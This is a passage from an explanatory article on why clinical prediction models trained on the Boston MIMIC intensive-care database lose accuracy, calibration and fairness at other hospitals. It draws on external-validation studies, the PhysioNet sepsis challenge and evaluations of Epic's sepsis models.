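State figures suggest that the hospital treats relatively few poor patients. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, made up 13.0% of the hospital's payer mix in 2023, according to CHIA. CHIA's *FY24 Massachusetts Hospital Profiles Statewide* sets the threshold for a high-Medicaid hospital at 22.4%. None of these sources measures how far the intensive care patients in MIMIC differ from the people of Boston.

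The death rate may be the most important difference for a model that predicts death. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* compares patients on ventilators in MIMIC-IV with those in the multi-hospital eICU database. The MIMIC-IV patients were more severely ill, and 31.1% of them died in the hospital, compared with 18.2% of the eICU patients.

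A difference in death rates between two groups of patients changes the share of a model's alarms that are correct, even if the model works equally well on both groups. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will die (its *sensitivity*) and raises none for 80% of those who will survive (its *specificity*). In the MIMIC-III benchmark, 13.2% of patients died. Out of 1,000 such patients, the model raises an alarm for about 106 of the 132 who die and about 174 of the 868 who survive, so 38% of its 280 alarms are correct. In a unit where 5% of patients die, the same model produces 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 17% are correct.

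| Share of patients who die | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 13.2% (MIMIC-III benchmark) | 106 | 174 | 38% |
| 18.2% (eICU, ventilated) | 146 | 164 | 47% |
| 31.1% (MIMIC-IV, ventilated) | 249 | 138 | 64% |

If only the death rate differs, the AUROC is the same in all four rows, so it does not reveal the problem. Doctors in the unit with the 5% death rate would see almost five false alarms for every correct one, and might start to ignore the alarms. A hospital that knows its death rate can predict this and raise the threshold for an alarm, but the model will then miss more deaths. Sensitivity and specificity usually vary between hospitals too, so the actual change could be larger or smaller.

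### Treatment

Beth Israel Deaconess is also a teaching hospital. The CHIA profile for 2024 lists about 90 trainee doctors for every 100 beds, and the state counts any hospital with at least 25 as a teaching hospital. Barlas cites research that found lower death rates in American teaching hospitals than in others. A model built on MIMIC learns survival rates under this kind of staffing, so it may overestimate survival for similar patients in a small community hospital.

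Some numbers in a patient's chart record treatment decisions. For example, doctors choose a ventilator's oxygen level, though it appears alongside blood pressure and temperature. If doctors in Boston turn the oxygen up only for very sick patients, a model can learn that a high setting means danger. It will then overestimate the risk in a hospital where doctors routinely use more oxygen. Sharafutdinov, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, compared MIMIC-III with three German hospitals. The oxygen level and the pressure that a ventilator maintains between breaths were among the measurements whose ranges matched poorly in some comparisons, possibly because the hospitals treat patients differently.

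Barlas suggests that the bedside record system, MetaVision, may also affect care. One study found that patients left intensive care sooner after a French hospital introduced it. The evidence is weak because the study covers one specialised unit and Barlas took it from a selection on the manufacturer's website.

### Measurement

Staff decide what to measure and when, and their decisions can be more informative than the results. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two other large Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General. For each common laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing alone predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one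 of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

Their main example is the white blood cell count, which can rise with an infection and fall when the bone marrow fails. Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. had higher rates, 93.0% if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors seldom order the test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

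Agniel and colleagues point out that a model using such patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals order tests differently. Their figures don't apply directly to MIMIC, because they included outpatients and part of the effect came from the difference between inpatients and outpatients. In an intensive care unit everyone is seriously ill and staff work through the night, so the hour of a test is probably less informative. The number of tests may still be very informative. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

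MIMIC also shows clear changes over time in what staff chose to measure. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) counted 39,086 screening samples for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in the MIMIC-IV records from 2008–2010, but only 5,657 in those from 2017–2019. A model that relied on the presence of a screening sample in the early years would have had far fewer samples to use in the later ones.

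### Records and codes

Measurements are not always recorded at the time they were taken. Nurses used to write observations on paper charts divided into hours, and they kept this habit after the move to computers. Barlas gives the example of an observation made at 4:23 that appears in MIMIC-IV as 4:00. If the patient received a drug at 4:10, the observation would wrongly appear to come before the drug. Continuous signals such as heart rate usually have exact times. Barlas advises against models that depend on very precise times, which is sensible for any hospital with similar habits.

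The MIMIC team removes the "Social History" section from discharge summaries because its details could identify people. Models trained on MIMIC therefore lack that section's information about patients' circumstances, which doctors in Boston could read. This gap comes from protecting privacy rather than from anything peculiar to the hospital, so other databases that remove the same section would also have it.

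Diagnosis codes determine which patients count as having a disease. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, has its own code in ICD-10, the version of the International Classification of Diseases that the German hospitals used. MIMIC-III uses the older ICD-9, which has no specific code for ARDS, so Sharafutdinov and colleagues had to identify the Boston patients by five broader codes for lung failure. They also required patients in both countries to have low blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied, but the two groups still didn't meet quite the same definition of ARDS.

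### Can a computer recognise the hospital?

Sharafutdinov and colleagues compared 7,683 patients from MIMIC-III with 17,411 from the three German hospitals, all adults who had spent at least a day on a ventilator. The German patients were three to five years older on average. Between 28% and 44% of them died, depending on the hospital, compared with 16.6% of the MIMIC-III patients. The MIMIC-III death rate was about half that of the ventilated MIMIC-IV patients in the comparison with eICU, so the way researchers select patients can matter as much as the choice of hospital.

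The team described each patient's first day in intensive care by 21 measurements, then trained classifiers to tell which of two hospitals a patient came from. The best classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every pair of hospitals, including pairs of German ones, and above 0.99 whenever one of the two was MIMIC's Boston hospital. An AUROC above 0.99 means that, given one random patient from Boston and one from a German hospital, the classifier would rank the Boston patient as more likely to be from Boston more than 99% of the time.

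This shows that the hospitals' data differ systematically, but it doesn't prove that predictions fail, because the classifier can use any difference, including one unrelated to illness. If two hospitals had identical patients but one rounded temperatures to the nearest degree and the other to the nearest tenth, a classifier could recognise the hospital almost every time, yet a model that predicts death would work about equally well in both. The study may even have created such a clue. A measurement could be missing for up to 30% of patients, and the researchers filled each gap with that hospital's median, so the same number could recur in many patients from one hospital and in few from the others.

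They also trained a model in each hospital to identify patients who had ARDS on their first day, and tested it in the other three. The German models lost the most accuracy in MIMIC, where the AUROC fell by 0.26 for the model from Hospital B and by 0.13 for the one from Hospital A. The model trained on MIMIC transferred best, even though the Boston hospital was the easiest to recognise. The model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in Hospital A, and it did slightly better in the other two than it had in Boston.

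The researchers attribute the difference to MIMIC's more varied patients. For each pair of measurements, they drew the smallest convex outline around one hospital's patients and counted how many patients from another hospital fell inside it. MIMIC's outlines contained nearly all of the German patients, but the German outlines contained fewer of MIMIC's. The MIMIC training data therefore included values like those in Germany, while models trained on the German data had to extrapolate.

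These results are less favourable to MIMIC than they look. The model trained on MIMIC had an AUROC of 0.79 on MIMIC patients and slightly more at Hospital B, but Hospital B's own model scored 0.94 there. Hospital B's model fell by 0.26, to 0.68, when tested on MIMIC patients, but even the model trained on MIMIC scored only 0.79 on them, perhaps because the ARDS labels were vaguer. More than half of the fall may therefore reflect a harder task. Hospital B also had only 86 patients with ARDS, so its figures are imprecise.

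Differences between hospitals are also hard to separate from changes over time here. The MIMIC data date from 2001 to 2012, Hospital A's from 2009 to 2019, and the others' from after 2012, when doctors adopted a new definition of ARDS. Finding out whether predictions of death fail at other hospitals requires direct tests, such as Röösli and colleagues' comparison of MIMIC with Stanford.

### The same hospital in later years

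Distribution shift can occur over time within the same Boston hospital. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to see the real year of each admission in MIMIC-III. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 ICU stays to predict death in the unit. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year, as a hospital that updated its model annually would.

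When the hospital moved from its old bedside record system, CareVue, to MetaVision in 2008, nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that used the raw codes lost its heart rate input and received a code it hadn't been trained on. The AUROC of a random forest, a common type of model, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Most models didn't recover quickly even when the researchers retrained them every year.

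Nestor and colleagues then had experts group the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes counted as heart rate. This reduced the largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06. Most of that fall had therefore come from the labels on the data, not from changes in patients or care. For predicting whether a patient would stay more than three days, the grouping reduced the largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

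The usual way of testing, which mixes all the years and chooses test patients at random, had hidden the problem. Tested this way, the random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, but it averaged only 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. A random test set is thus a poor guide to next year's performance unless researchers have first dealt with changes in the records.

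MIMIC-IV avoids this break because its intensive care records all come from MetaVision, but it has another in October 2015, when the hospital switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Yang and colleagues studied the effect in an investigation by MIT researchers and the health news outlet STAT. They built imitations of two commercial systems that warn of sepsis. One used diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and vital signs, the same kinds of information as the model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. The other imitated a system from Dascena that uses only age and six vital signs. The team built a neural network version and a logistic regression version of each, trained them on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients.

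| Information used | Type of model | AUROC, 2008–2010 | AUROC, 2014–2016 | AUROC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic type | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic type | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic type without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic type without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena type | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
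| Dascena type | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By 2017–2019 the Epic-type network was barely better than guessing. Removing the diagnosis codes improved its performance greatly in those years and reduced it very little in the early ones. But removing them hardly helped the logistic regression, which still lost about 0.08. The code change therefore explains the network's collapse but not the simpler model's slower decline.

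Some of that decline may come from how the outcome was defined. Yang and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time when doctors ordered antibiotics and took a sample to test for infection. In later years staff took fewer samples during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12, though patients weren't necessarily becoming septic any later. Doctors told the team that the hospital's recent takeovers and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients and, in turn, its routines.

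The experiment used imitations of the commercial products, so it doesn't show how the products themselves performed. The researchers also didn't retrain the models, as a careful hospital might have done. The experiment did include changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour, the three kinds of change that Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* describes in its summary of work by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues.

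The patients' vital signs seem to have changed much less than the records. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares average heart and breathing rates in MIMIC-IV between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022. Both averages barely changed, and the differences are statistically significant only because the samples are so large. This fits the steadier results of the models that used vital signs.

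A hospital's mix of patients can also change suddenly. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients. One likely reason is that fewer patients were in for planned surgery, and those who remained were sicker.

### Is every hospital unusual?

Defenders of MIMIC can reply that any hospital would look unusual if studied this closely. If so, the mistake is relying on a single hospital, and it matters little that the hospital is Beth Israel Deaconess.

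Most of the evidence suggests that data from any other single hospital would have similar problems. The classifiers could also tell the German hospitals apart, and the German models lost more accuracy in Boston than the Boston model lost in Germany. Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of tests was informative at two other hospitals. Hospitals across the United States switched to ICD-10 in October 2015, so a database from any of them would contain the same break. If researchers had to rely on a single hospital, one with patients as varied as MIMIC's might even be a good choice, although the evidence for that advantage comes from one study of one condition.

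The reply is weaker for hospitals that differ from Beth Israel Deaconess in consistent ways. Only six of the 61 acute hospitals in Massachusetts are academic medical centres, according to CHIA. Small community hospitals tend to have fewer specialists and patients with less complex conditions, and none of the comparisons above tested a MIMIC model in one. Data from a second academic centre would do little to fill that gap.

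Because so many researchers use data from the same hospital, agreement among MIMIC studies is weaker evidence for a method than agreement among the same number of studies from different hospitals. Models pick up a hospital's local habits, and when every study uses MIMIC, the same habits can favour the same method each time. If a method did well in most studies from different hospitals, its success would probably depend little on any one hospital's habits.

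## How models built on MIMIC perform in other hospitals

Testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data shows directly whether differences between hospitals make it less accurate, but researchers seldom do this test, called external validation. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) looked for studies up to December 2023 that used machine learning to warn that an intensive care patient would deteriorate within the next week. Of the 572 studies they found, 84 (14.7%) included an external validation. The share rose from 2 of 28 studies (7.1%) in 2018 to 32 of 134 (23.9%) towards the end of the period.

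### The average loss

All but two of the 84 studies reported an AUROC. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in the original test, and the true average drop probably lies between 0.027 and 0.052. The drop was about the same for models that predict death as for the others.

Kallout and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.84 for models built on open databases. A loss of 0.037 would reduce that to about 0.80. Since guessing gives 0.5, a model with the median score would lose roughly a tenth of its advantage over guessing and would still rank patients fairly well.

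The spread of results is more worrying than the average. In 49.5% of cases the AUROC fell by more than 0.05, and in 5.5% it rose by more than 0.05. The largest gain was 0.140. The largest loss was 0.391, which is enough to make an almost perfect model only slightly better than guessing. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere cannot tell in advance how much its performance will change.

MIMIC appears in 67 of the 84 validated studies (80%), compared with 60% of all 572 studies. Researchers used it to build the model in 38 studies, to test a model built on other data in 20, and for both purposes in nine. The eICU database appears in 49 studies, and in 36 of the 84, researchers used only MIMIC and eICU data. A typical test of whether a model works in another hospital therefore uses data from Beth Israel Deaconess, either to build the model or to test it.

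Rockenschaub and colleagues object that researchers around the world judge models largely by how well they work on one American hospital's patients. They think a model meant for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals, and that a good result in Boston is little evidence of how it will perform there. Only 14 of the validated studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU, too few to calculate whether models built on MIMIC lose more accuracy than models built on other data.

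The review gives several reasons why the true loss may be larger than 0.037. Researchers who test a model at another hospital may have designed it to work elsewhere, so the 488 studies without such a test could contain models that transfer less well. There is also no reason to expect a model to improve much at a new hospital, so a large gain probably means that the patients there were easier to rank, and such gains offset real losses in the average. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that researchers also train a model on the new hospital's own data, to show how well any model could have done there. AUROC may also fall less than other measures when a model is moved to a new hospital.

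However, part of the average fall reported in the review may have nothing to do with the change of hospital. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that scored best in the original hospital. The best of several scores is usually partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new patients.

### One model from Boston to Stanford

*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) is the most useful study of what goes wrong when a model moves to another hospital, which an average over such different studies cannot show. It uses the MIMIC-III benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues. The researchers chose the neural network with the best AUROC among the benchmark's single-task models for predicting death in hospital. Several dozen other teams had already used the benchmark to compare methods for this task, but had not reported how the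 model performed elsewhere or for different groups of patients.

Röösli and colleagues first rebuilt the model on MIMIC-III and got an AUROC of 0.861, almost exactly the published 0.862. They then ran it unchanged on Stanford intensive care patients from 2014 to 2019, selected by the same rules. Lastly, they trained the same type of network from scratch on one set of Stanford patients and tested it on another.

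| | MIMIC-III | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| ICU stays | 21,139 | 6,407 |
| Died in hospital | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Aged 70 or over | 43% | 37% |
| White (non-Hispanic) | 71.2% | 52.5% |
| Black | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Hispanic | 3.2% | 15.8% |
| Asian | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| Insured by Medicare | 58.1% | 51.8% |
| Insured by Medicaid | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Privately insured | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Stanford's patients were younger than MIMIC's, less often White and less likely to die. Their blood pressure was also recorded less often. The average Stanford stay had a systolic reading in 20 of the 48 hours, compared with 43 in MIMIC. But height was missing from 81% of MIMIC stays and only about 10% of Stanford's.

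| Measure | MIMIC model in Boston | MIMIC model at Stanford | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Share of deaths caught | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Death rate among test patients | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The AUROC fell by 0.034, close to the average drop that Rockenschaub and colleagues later found, and Röösli and colleagues describe it as stable. But the share of deaths that the model flagged fell by more than a quarter, from 29 of the 116 deaths per 1,000 patients in Boston to 19 of the 102 deaths per 1,000 patients at Stanford.

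Accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, rose at the same time, but it is nearly useless as a measure for a rare outcome. Predicting survival for every Stanford patient would have been right 89.8% of the time, less than one percentage point below the model's accuracy.

### Why the AUROC hid the problem

An alarm depends on the size of the predicted risk, which the AUROC does not measure. In this study, the model raised an alarm when the predicted risk of death passed 50%. Its predictions were too low at Stanford, where the average predicted risk was 7.0% and the death rate was 10.2%. The gap had been much smaller in Boston, where the average predicted risk was 10.4% and the death rate was 11.6%.

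At Stanford, the number of alarms fell from about 48 to 29 per 1,000 patients, as one would expect from a model that underestimates risk. If a model shrank every risk by the same proportion as the Stanford average, a patient whose risk should be 60% would get 41% and no longer set off the alarm, but the AUROC would not change. The actual errors at Stanford were less regular and were clearest among patients at lower risk, and the ranking of patients also got somewhat worse.

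The fall in deaths caught is partly a result of the 50% threshold, so a hospital could reverse some of it by lowering the threshold. Few doctors would want to wait for a predicted risk of 50% anyway, since the model missed three quarters of the deaths at that threshold even in Boston. A hospital could choose a better threshold by checking the model on its own patients, but it would have no reason to check if it looked only at the AUROC.

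The drop in performance was clearer in the AUPRC, which fell by 0.091. AUPRC tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer, and deaths were slightly rarer at Stanford. But the retrained model reached 0.500 on patients with the same death rate, so most of the fall probably came from moving the model to Stanford. This is uncertain because the retrained model had a small test set, and its AUPRC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

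The retrained model ranked patients better and raised fewer false alarms than the one from Boston, but it caught no more deaths and still underestimated the risk in every group of patients the researchers examined. Röösli and colleagues mainly blame the rarity of deaths, which gives a model many more survivors than deaths to learn from. That imbalance would arise with any hospital's data.

Stanford, like Beth Israel Deaconess, is a wealthy teaching hospital, so the model may do worse in a small community hospital. However, the Stanford patients were treated later than those in MIMIC-III, so some of the loss in accuracy may be due to changes over time, and the model might have become less accurate in Boston too.

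### Results for Black and publicly insured patients

Röösli and colleagues also compared the model's performance across patient groups. In MIMIC-III, patients on Medicaid and patients with private insurance had almost the same death rate (8.5% and 8.3%), but the model was clearly worse at ranking the Medicaid patients by risk of death. It also did worse for Black patients than for White patients.

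At Stanford, the model's performance no longer differed much by insurance, but the model still did worse for Black patients than for White patients, although their death rates were similar (9.3% and 8.7%). Its predictions were slightly better for Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients. After retraining on Stanford's data, the model again did worse for Medicaid patients, and the gap between Black and White patients widened.

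If MIMIC's Boston data had caused the gap, training on local data should have reduced it, but it did not. A shortage of Black patients in the data may explain part of the gap, as the researchers suggest, but it cannot explain all of it, because MIMIC-III has far fewer Asian and Hispanic patients than Black patients and the model showed no similar weakness for them.

Only 354 of the Stanford stays were by Black patients, and about 33 of those ended in death. The retrained model was tested on just a fraction of these stays, so the estimate of the gap's size at Stanford is imprecise. The gap appeared at both hospitals and with both models, which is more informative than its exact size at Stanford.

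In both hospitals, the MIMIC model underestimated risk more for Medicare patients, who were mostly older, than for other insurance groups. Medicare patients also had more long-term illness than other patients with the same predicted risk. If a hospital used such predictions to decide who needs the most attention, its older patients could receive too little.

The retrained model was worse at identifying which patients would die among Black patients than among any other ethnic group, even though its average predicted risk was closest to the truth for them. Checking only average calibration would have missed this problem. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is fair has to check, separately for each group, both average calibration and how well the model distinguishes patients who die from those who survive.

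### A sepsis competition with a hidden hospital

PhysioNet's yearly competition in 2019 tested how well algorithms transfer to a new hospital system (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019, *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*). Teams had to predict sepsis hour by hour, ideally at least six hours before it began. The organisers released the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems for training. They kept back further patients from both, along with all the data from a third, unnamed system. Teams submitted their code, and the organisers ran each team's chosen entry on the third system's data only once, so nobody could adjust an algorithm to suit it.

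The public data came from two hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Of the patients in these data, 8.8% at Beth Israel Deaconess and 5.7% at Emory developed sepsis by the organisers' definition.

The organisers thought that AUROC was a poor guide to whether a warning would help anyone, so they devised a *utility score*. Every hour, the algorithm either raises an alarm for a patient or stays silent, and it gains or loses points accordingly:

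- For a patient who develops sepsis, an alarm earns points from 12 hours before the onset until three hours after it, with the most points at six hours before. An alarm more than 12 hours ahead costs a little.
- Silence about such a patient costs nothing at first. From six hours before the onset it costs more with each hour that passes.
- For a patient who never develops sepsis, each alarm costs a little and silence costs nothing.

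The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients, then rescale the total so that the best possible algorithm scores 1 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0:

utility score = (total − total with no alarms) ÷ (best possible total − total with no alarms)

Suppose perfect alarms would earn 1,000 points at a hospital and never raising an alarm would lose 1,000. An algorithm with a total of 0 points then scores 0.5. One with a total of −1,200 scores −0.1, so the hospital would have been better off without it by the organisers' valuation of early warnings and false alarms.

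In all, 104 teams submitted 853 entries. The table shows the five highest-ranked teams and the best unofficial entry.

| Final rank | All three hospitals | Beth Israel Deaconess | Emory | Hidden hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
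| Unofficial | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 |

Every one of these algorithms was useful in the two hospitals that had supplied training data, but worse than using no algorithm in the third. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (Clifford, 2020), an editorial by one of the organisers, concludes that no high-scoring algorithm fully generalised to the new hospital. According to Clifford, entrants in such competitions often merge the public databases and ignore the differences between them. Some may also include the patient's hospital as an input, which makes the model more likely to learn local practices.

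The competition also offers some evidence on whether methods rank the same at other hospitals as they do in Boston. Reyna and colleagues compared the algorithms' rankings at each pair of hospitals, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Pair of hospitals | Ranking by AUROC | Ranking by utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory | 0.97 | 0.95 |
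| Beth Israel Deaconess and hidden hospital | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Emory and hidden hospital | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The algorithms that had high AUROCs in Boston also had high AUROCs at the hidden hospital, but a team's utility score in Boston did not predict its utility score there. The results could therefore be used to defend or criticize MIMIC, depending on the metric.

The most likely explanation is again the alarm threshold, which strongly affects the utility score but does not affect AUROC. The teams had chosen their thresholds to suit data from Boston and Emory. If sepsis was rarer at the hidden hospital, or if the algorithms overestimated the risk there, the same thresholds would have produced many false alarms. Some of these algorithms might have become useful after a simple adjustment to local data. Without that adjustment, a hospital that chose the algorithm ranked first in Boston could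 have done worse than with no algorithm.

The high AUROC correlations also need caution because they cover strong and weak entries together. They show that an algorithm that did badly in Boston usually did badly elsewhere, but not that the best algorithms could be told apart from the good ones. The competition also tested only finished algorithms, so it didn't test whether the method that wins in Boston would win again if the third hospital trained every method on its own patients.

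### Other American hospitals, and Germany

Models also lose accuracy when they move between hospitals unconnected to MIMIC. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested this with the eICU database. They took the ten hospitals with the most patients and trained a logistic regression in each to predict death from 14 standard inputs, such as age and blood pressure. To keep the comparison fair, they used 1,631 stays from each hospital. They tested each model in the other nine hospitals.

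The median loss in AUROC was only 0.018, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. But the loss depended heavily on which hospital's data was used to build the model. The model from the hospital with the most patients, which had an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087, almost five times as much. If researchers had built their models on that hospital's data, an obvious choice given its size, the models would have performed far worse elsewhere.

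Calibration also worsened. Singh and colleagues measured it by the *calibration slope*, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, that is, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The median slope in a new hospital was 0.85.

The losses almost vanished when the researchers grouped the hospitals into four regions of the United States and tested each region's models in the other regions. The median loss in AUROC was 0.001 and the median slope was 0.97. A regional model could still be unsafe in a particular hospital, because each regional test mixed patients from many hospitals, so good and bad results in single hospitals could average out. The regional models were also trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, which could partly explain the smaller losses. All the hospitals belonged to the same remote-monitoring programme, which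 may make them more alike than American hospitals in general.

Clifford's editorial gives a less reassuring example, a logistic regression trained on 200,000 stays in 25 hospitals. How well it predicted death varied widely between hospitals, and it did particularly poorly in the southeast compared with the west and midwest. Clifford presents the results hospital by hospital, which may be why they look much more uneven than Singh and colleagues' regional averages.

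Grouping hospitals by region did not remove differences between racial groups either. Singh and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. The share of deaths that a model missed differed between the two groups by a median of about 9 percentage points when models were moved between hospitals and 4 between regions. Neither group consistently fared worse. Combining the three minorities may have hidden a clearer pattern, since at Stanford the MIMIC model performed badly for Black patients but slightly better for Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

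The worst reported transfer of a MIMIC model was at Düsseldorf's university hospital, where a neural network that predicted returns to intensive care did little better than guessing, although it had worked well on MIMIC-III. Kessler, Dewitz and colleagues at the hospital investigated why in *Challenges of Generalizing Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*. The model's original developers had prepared both datasets in the same way and used only measurements that both contained. Kessler and colleagues found clear differences between the two sets of patients in age, height and weight, and in the patterns of temperature and blood oxygen over time. They suspect that some of these differences come from how staff take and record measurements.

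Careless data preparation may be another cause of the model's failure. The study's reported average height for the MIMIC patients is 139 centimetres, which is impossible for a group of adults. Missing heights entered as zero could produce that average, as could newborns left in the data. If the model was trained on data with similar faults, part of its failure came from this carelessness and would have happened with any database.

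The result also contrasts with that of Sharafutdinov and colleagues, whose MIMIC model for severe lung failure worked about as well in three German hospitals as in Boston. The different tasks may explain this. Lung failure shows in a patient's measurements on the same day, while a return to intensive care depends partly on when doctors discharge patients and how many beds are free, both of which vary between hospitals. If a model for one outcome transfers well between two countries, that is therefore weak evidence that a model for another outcome will too.

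### A model built without MIMIC

If MIMIC were the main reason models fail in other hospitals, companies with other data should be able to avoid the problem. Epic built its first sepsis model on private data from several health systems and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, but *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three independent studies with a total sample of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. Published AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

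The shortfall of at least 0.11 is about three times the average loss in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Epic's model covers whole hospitals and researchers define sepsis in different ways. Still, the shortfall shows that a model built on private data from several health systems can fail elsewhere.

Epic's model had other problems besides the move to new hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's warnings came too late to be informative. They add that Epic had evaluated the model against outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. If Epic had published its data and code, outside researchers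 could more easily have found both faults before hospitals adopted the model, which supports the case for open databases.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a more flexible method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues compared the real-time predictions of both versions for 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Sepsis was involved in 3.3% of the visits. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

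| Second version of Epic's model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

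The second row shows the threshold problem again. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alarm at 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Even at the right threshold, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis in the following 12 hours.

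The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites with only large specialist centres, and best at the two that include community or safety-net hospitals. Wong and colleagues think this is mainly because sepsis already present when patients arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. If they are right, a difference in AUROC between two hospitals can come from harder cases as well as from a poor fit between model and hospital. Sepsis may then also be hard to predict at a specialist centre like Beth Israel Deaconess, and a model that scores modestly there could do better in an ordinary hospital.

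These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts may also have led doctors to order more of the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis in the data, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before switching it on, so the study cannot show how well it works without that step. Even after this adjustment, the AUROC differed by 0.10 between the best and worst sites.

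## Would more databases or local testing solve the problem?

Researchers have proposed three remedies for models that fail in new hospitals. They can train a model on data from several hospitals, so that it depends less on any one hospital's practices. They can test a finished model in several hospitals, which shows how much its performance varies but doesn't improve the model. Or the hospital that wants to use the model can test it on its own patients and retrain it if necessary.

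### Training on several hospitals

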